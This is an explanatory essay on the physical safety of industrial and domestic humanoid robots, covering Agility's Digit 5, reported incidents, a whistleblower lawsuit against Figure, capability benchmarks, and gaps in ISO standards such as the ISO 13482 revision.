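Agility Robotics, an Oregon company, wants its industrial humanoid, the Digit 5, to respond to people before they touch it. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that the robot detects people nearby and stops or sits down if necessary. It also uses lights and sounds to warn them before it moves. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, describes it dropping to its knees when a person came around a corner.

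If a 60 kg robot kneels, lowering its center of mass from 0.9 to 0.4 m, a later fall releases about 235 J instead of 530 J. But dropping half a meter takes about 0.3 seconds in free fall, and a controlled movement takes longer. In 0.3 seconds, someone walking briskly covers another half meter. A kneeling robot also blocks the aisle, just as a stopped delivery robot blocks a curb ramp.

Agility had good reason to try, because earlier Digits had to work behind barriers. An executive complained that nobody can put 150 robots in a warehouse if each needs a 10-by-20 plexiglass enclosure. If those dimensions are in feet, the enclosures would take up 30,000 square feet (about 2,800 m²).

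The company reports more than 65,000 hours of operation in customers' facilities. Nearly all those hours must come from robots behind barriers, because it unveiled the Digit 5 only in September 2026. They are good evidence that Digit can move bins but weak evidence that it is safe next to a person. Claims Journal also notes that legged humanoids remain riskier around people than similar robots on wheels. A wide, heavy wheeled base would prevent most falls, but a robot with one couldn't climb stairs.

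The Digit 5 can carry 50 lb, up from 35 lb. That load alone would release about 220 J if it fell from 1 m.

### Incidents and a lawsuit

There are few public reports of humanoids hurting people, because few humanoids work near the public. In June 2026, one, apparently a Unitree G1, kicked a child during a martial arts show in China. Kowal (2026), in *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu*, calls the kick accidental and reports that the incident ended well. Herda (2026), in *Robot kopol malé dieťa do brucha, incident vyvolal veľké obavy*, says the kick hit the child's stomach and asks who is to blame.

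A robot's limbs can be much more dangerous than you would expect from its walking speed. If the moving part of a leg weighs 3 kg and swings at 3 m/s, it has 13.5 J of kinetic energy, almost three times the mower limit, even when the robot is standing still. The organizers could have prevented this injury by using a rope to keep the audience more than a leg's length away.

A robot can also harm someone without exceeding any limit on force, since unwanted touching can be harmful whether or not it reaches a pain threshold. Jonniaux (October 2026) reported in *Un robot humanoïde accusé d'agression sexuelle sur une adolescente* that police in Cologne were investigating an alleged sexual assault on a teenage girl involving a humanoid.

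The main lawsuit, over harm that a robot could cause, was filed against Figure by Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, in a federal court in California on November 21, 2025. Gruendel says he warned executives that the robots "were powerful enough to fracture a human skull" (Ngo, *Engineer says he was fired*, 2025). Figure fired him in September, days after what his lawyers call his most direct and documented safety complaints (Newsio, 2025).

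According to Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, the complaint alleges that the Figure 02 produced more than enough force during testing to cause such a fracture. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports a further allegation that Figure dismissed several of his proposals for reducing risk because it wanted to reach the market quickly. Figure denies the claims and says it fired him for poor performance.

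Any robot that can lift a heavy box can probably hurt someone, so a strong arm isn't proof of a defect. The question is whether the control system reliably keeps the arm from using that force near a person's head, where ISO/TS 15066 permits no impact. Figure could help settle this by publishing its test results, including the speed, contact surface and peak force.

### What humanoids can do now

Humanoids are becoming useful enough for these risks to matter. Google DeepMind announced a new robot model in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026). In a proof of concept, a humanoid running the company's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. At one attempt a minute, that would mean about 19 failures in an eight-hour shift. On a production line, most of these would probably be dropped or misplaced parts that a worker can pick up.

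General-purpose language models can control humanoids too, though less reliably. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested them on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

Neither figure measures safety. Leaving a cup on the table and falling on a child each count as one failure, and a robot that steps on someone's foot while completing its task still counts as successful. A buyer would need to know how many times per hour the robot falls or hits something, and how hard.

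### Standards for robots that can fall

Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) summarizes a guide that looked at five ISO texts on the safety of humanoids and legged robots and found that ISO had not yet published any of them. The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from January 2027, so makers may have to comply with it before they have a finished standard to follow.

The most relevant text for homes is ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, the final draft of a new ISO 13482. It will replace the 2014 edition and cover personal and commercial robots. The 2024 draft has separate clauses on instability during travel, while carrying a load and after a collision. Other clauses cover stopping, force control, autonomous decisions and limits to operational spaces. For most hazards, the draft follows the order in ISO 12100, which puts design first and warnings last.

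ISO is drafting ISO 25785-1, on actively controlled stability, for factories and warehouses. The draft was still at the committee stage, and it applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It also leaves out robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls, even though a remotely driven humanoid falls just as hard as an autonomous one.

The same humanoid could therefore have to meet different standards in a warehouse and a shop. Le Fil Robotique advises companies to define where the robot will work, what it will do and who it will encounter before they talk to a manufacturer. Such a definition is close to an operational design domain.

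Other bodies are working on the gaps. The IEEE Humanoid Study Group's *A Pathway Study For Future Humanoid Standards* (2025) devotes a chapter to stability, and The Robot Report lists dynamic balance and behavior during a fall among the group's priorities. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a draft plan to write those standards by 2028.

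ISO has published one international standard for legged robots, but it measures performance. CCTV News (2026) reports that it tests how well they handle stairs, slopes and obstacles. A robot that does well on stairs should fall less often, but the score doesn't measure what happens to people below when it falls.

### The dispute over ISO 13482

In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, criticizes the revision of ISO 13482. Lee argues that safety depends on how the person and the robot affect each other. The robot changes what the person does, which changes what the robot detects and does next. Lee says the standard recognizes hazards from this interaction but sets no binding criteria or test methods for them.

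The magazine's introduction goes further and seems to overstate the problem when it says the update sets no limits and proposes no testing methods. The 2024 draft has verification sections for most hazards and an annex with an example of how to evaluate braking distance. But manufacturers have a lot of freedom. BSI's *ISO/TR 23482‑1*, which describes a companion document of test methods for the existing standard, explains that the manufacturer chooses tests based on its own risk assessment and may use different ones. The complaint about enforcement is also partly misdirected, since that is a job for governments and courts.

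Lee's question about whose body and behavior count as normal is harder to answer. Older adults are often the intended users of care robots, but Lee says the committees don't systematically include them. This matters because, for example, the pain tests behind ISO/TS 15066 used healthy adults. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, while fewer covered standards or social and ethical questions.

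Lee also rejects a tighter operating envelope as a solution. A robot that is safe only in standardized rooms with healthy adults, Lee argues, isn't really a domestic humanoid, because homes normally contain children, visitors, pets and clutter. This is a strong argument against limits on the room or the people in it, but a weaker one against limits on the robot itself. Even without control over who is in the kitchen, a maker can set how much the robot weighs, how fast it moves within reach of a person and whether it kneels before it shuts down.
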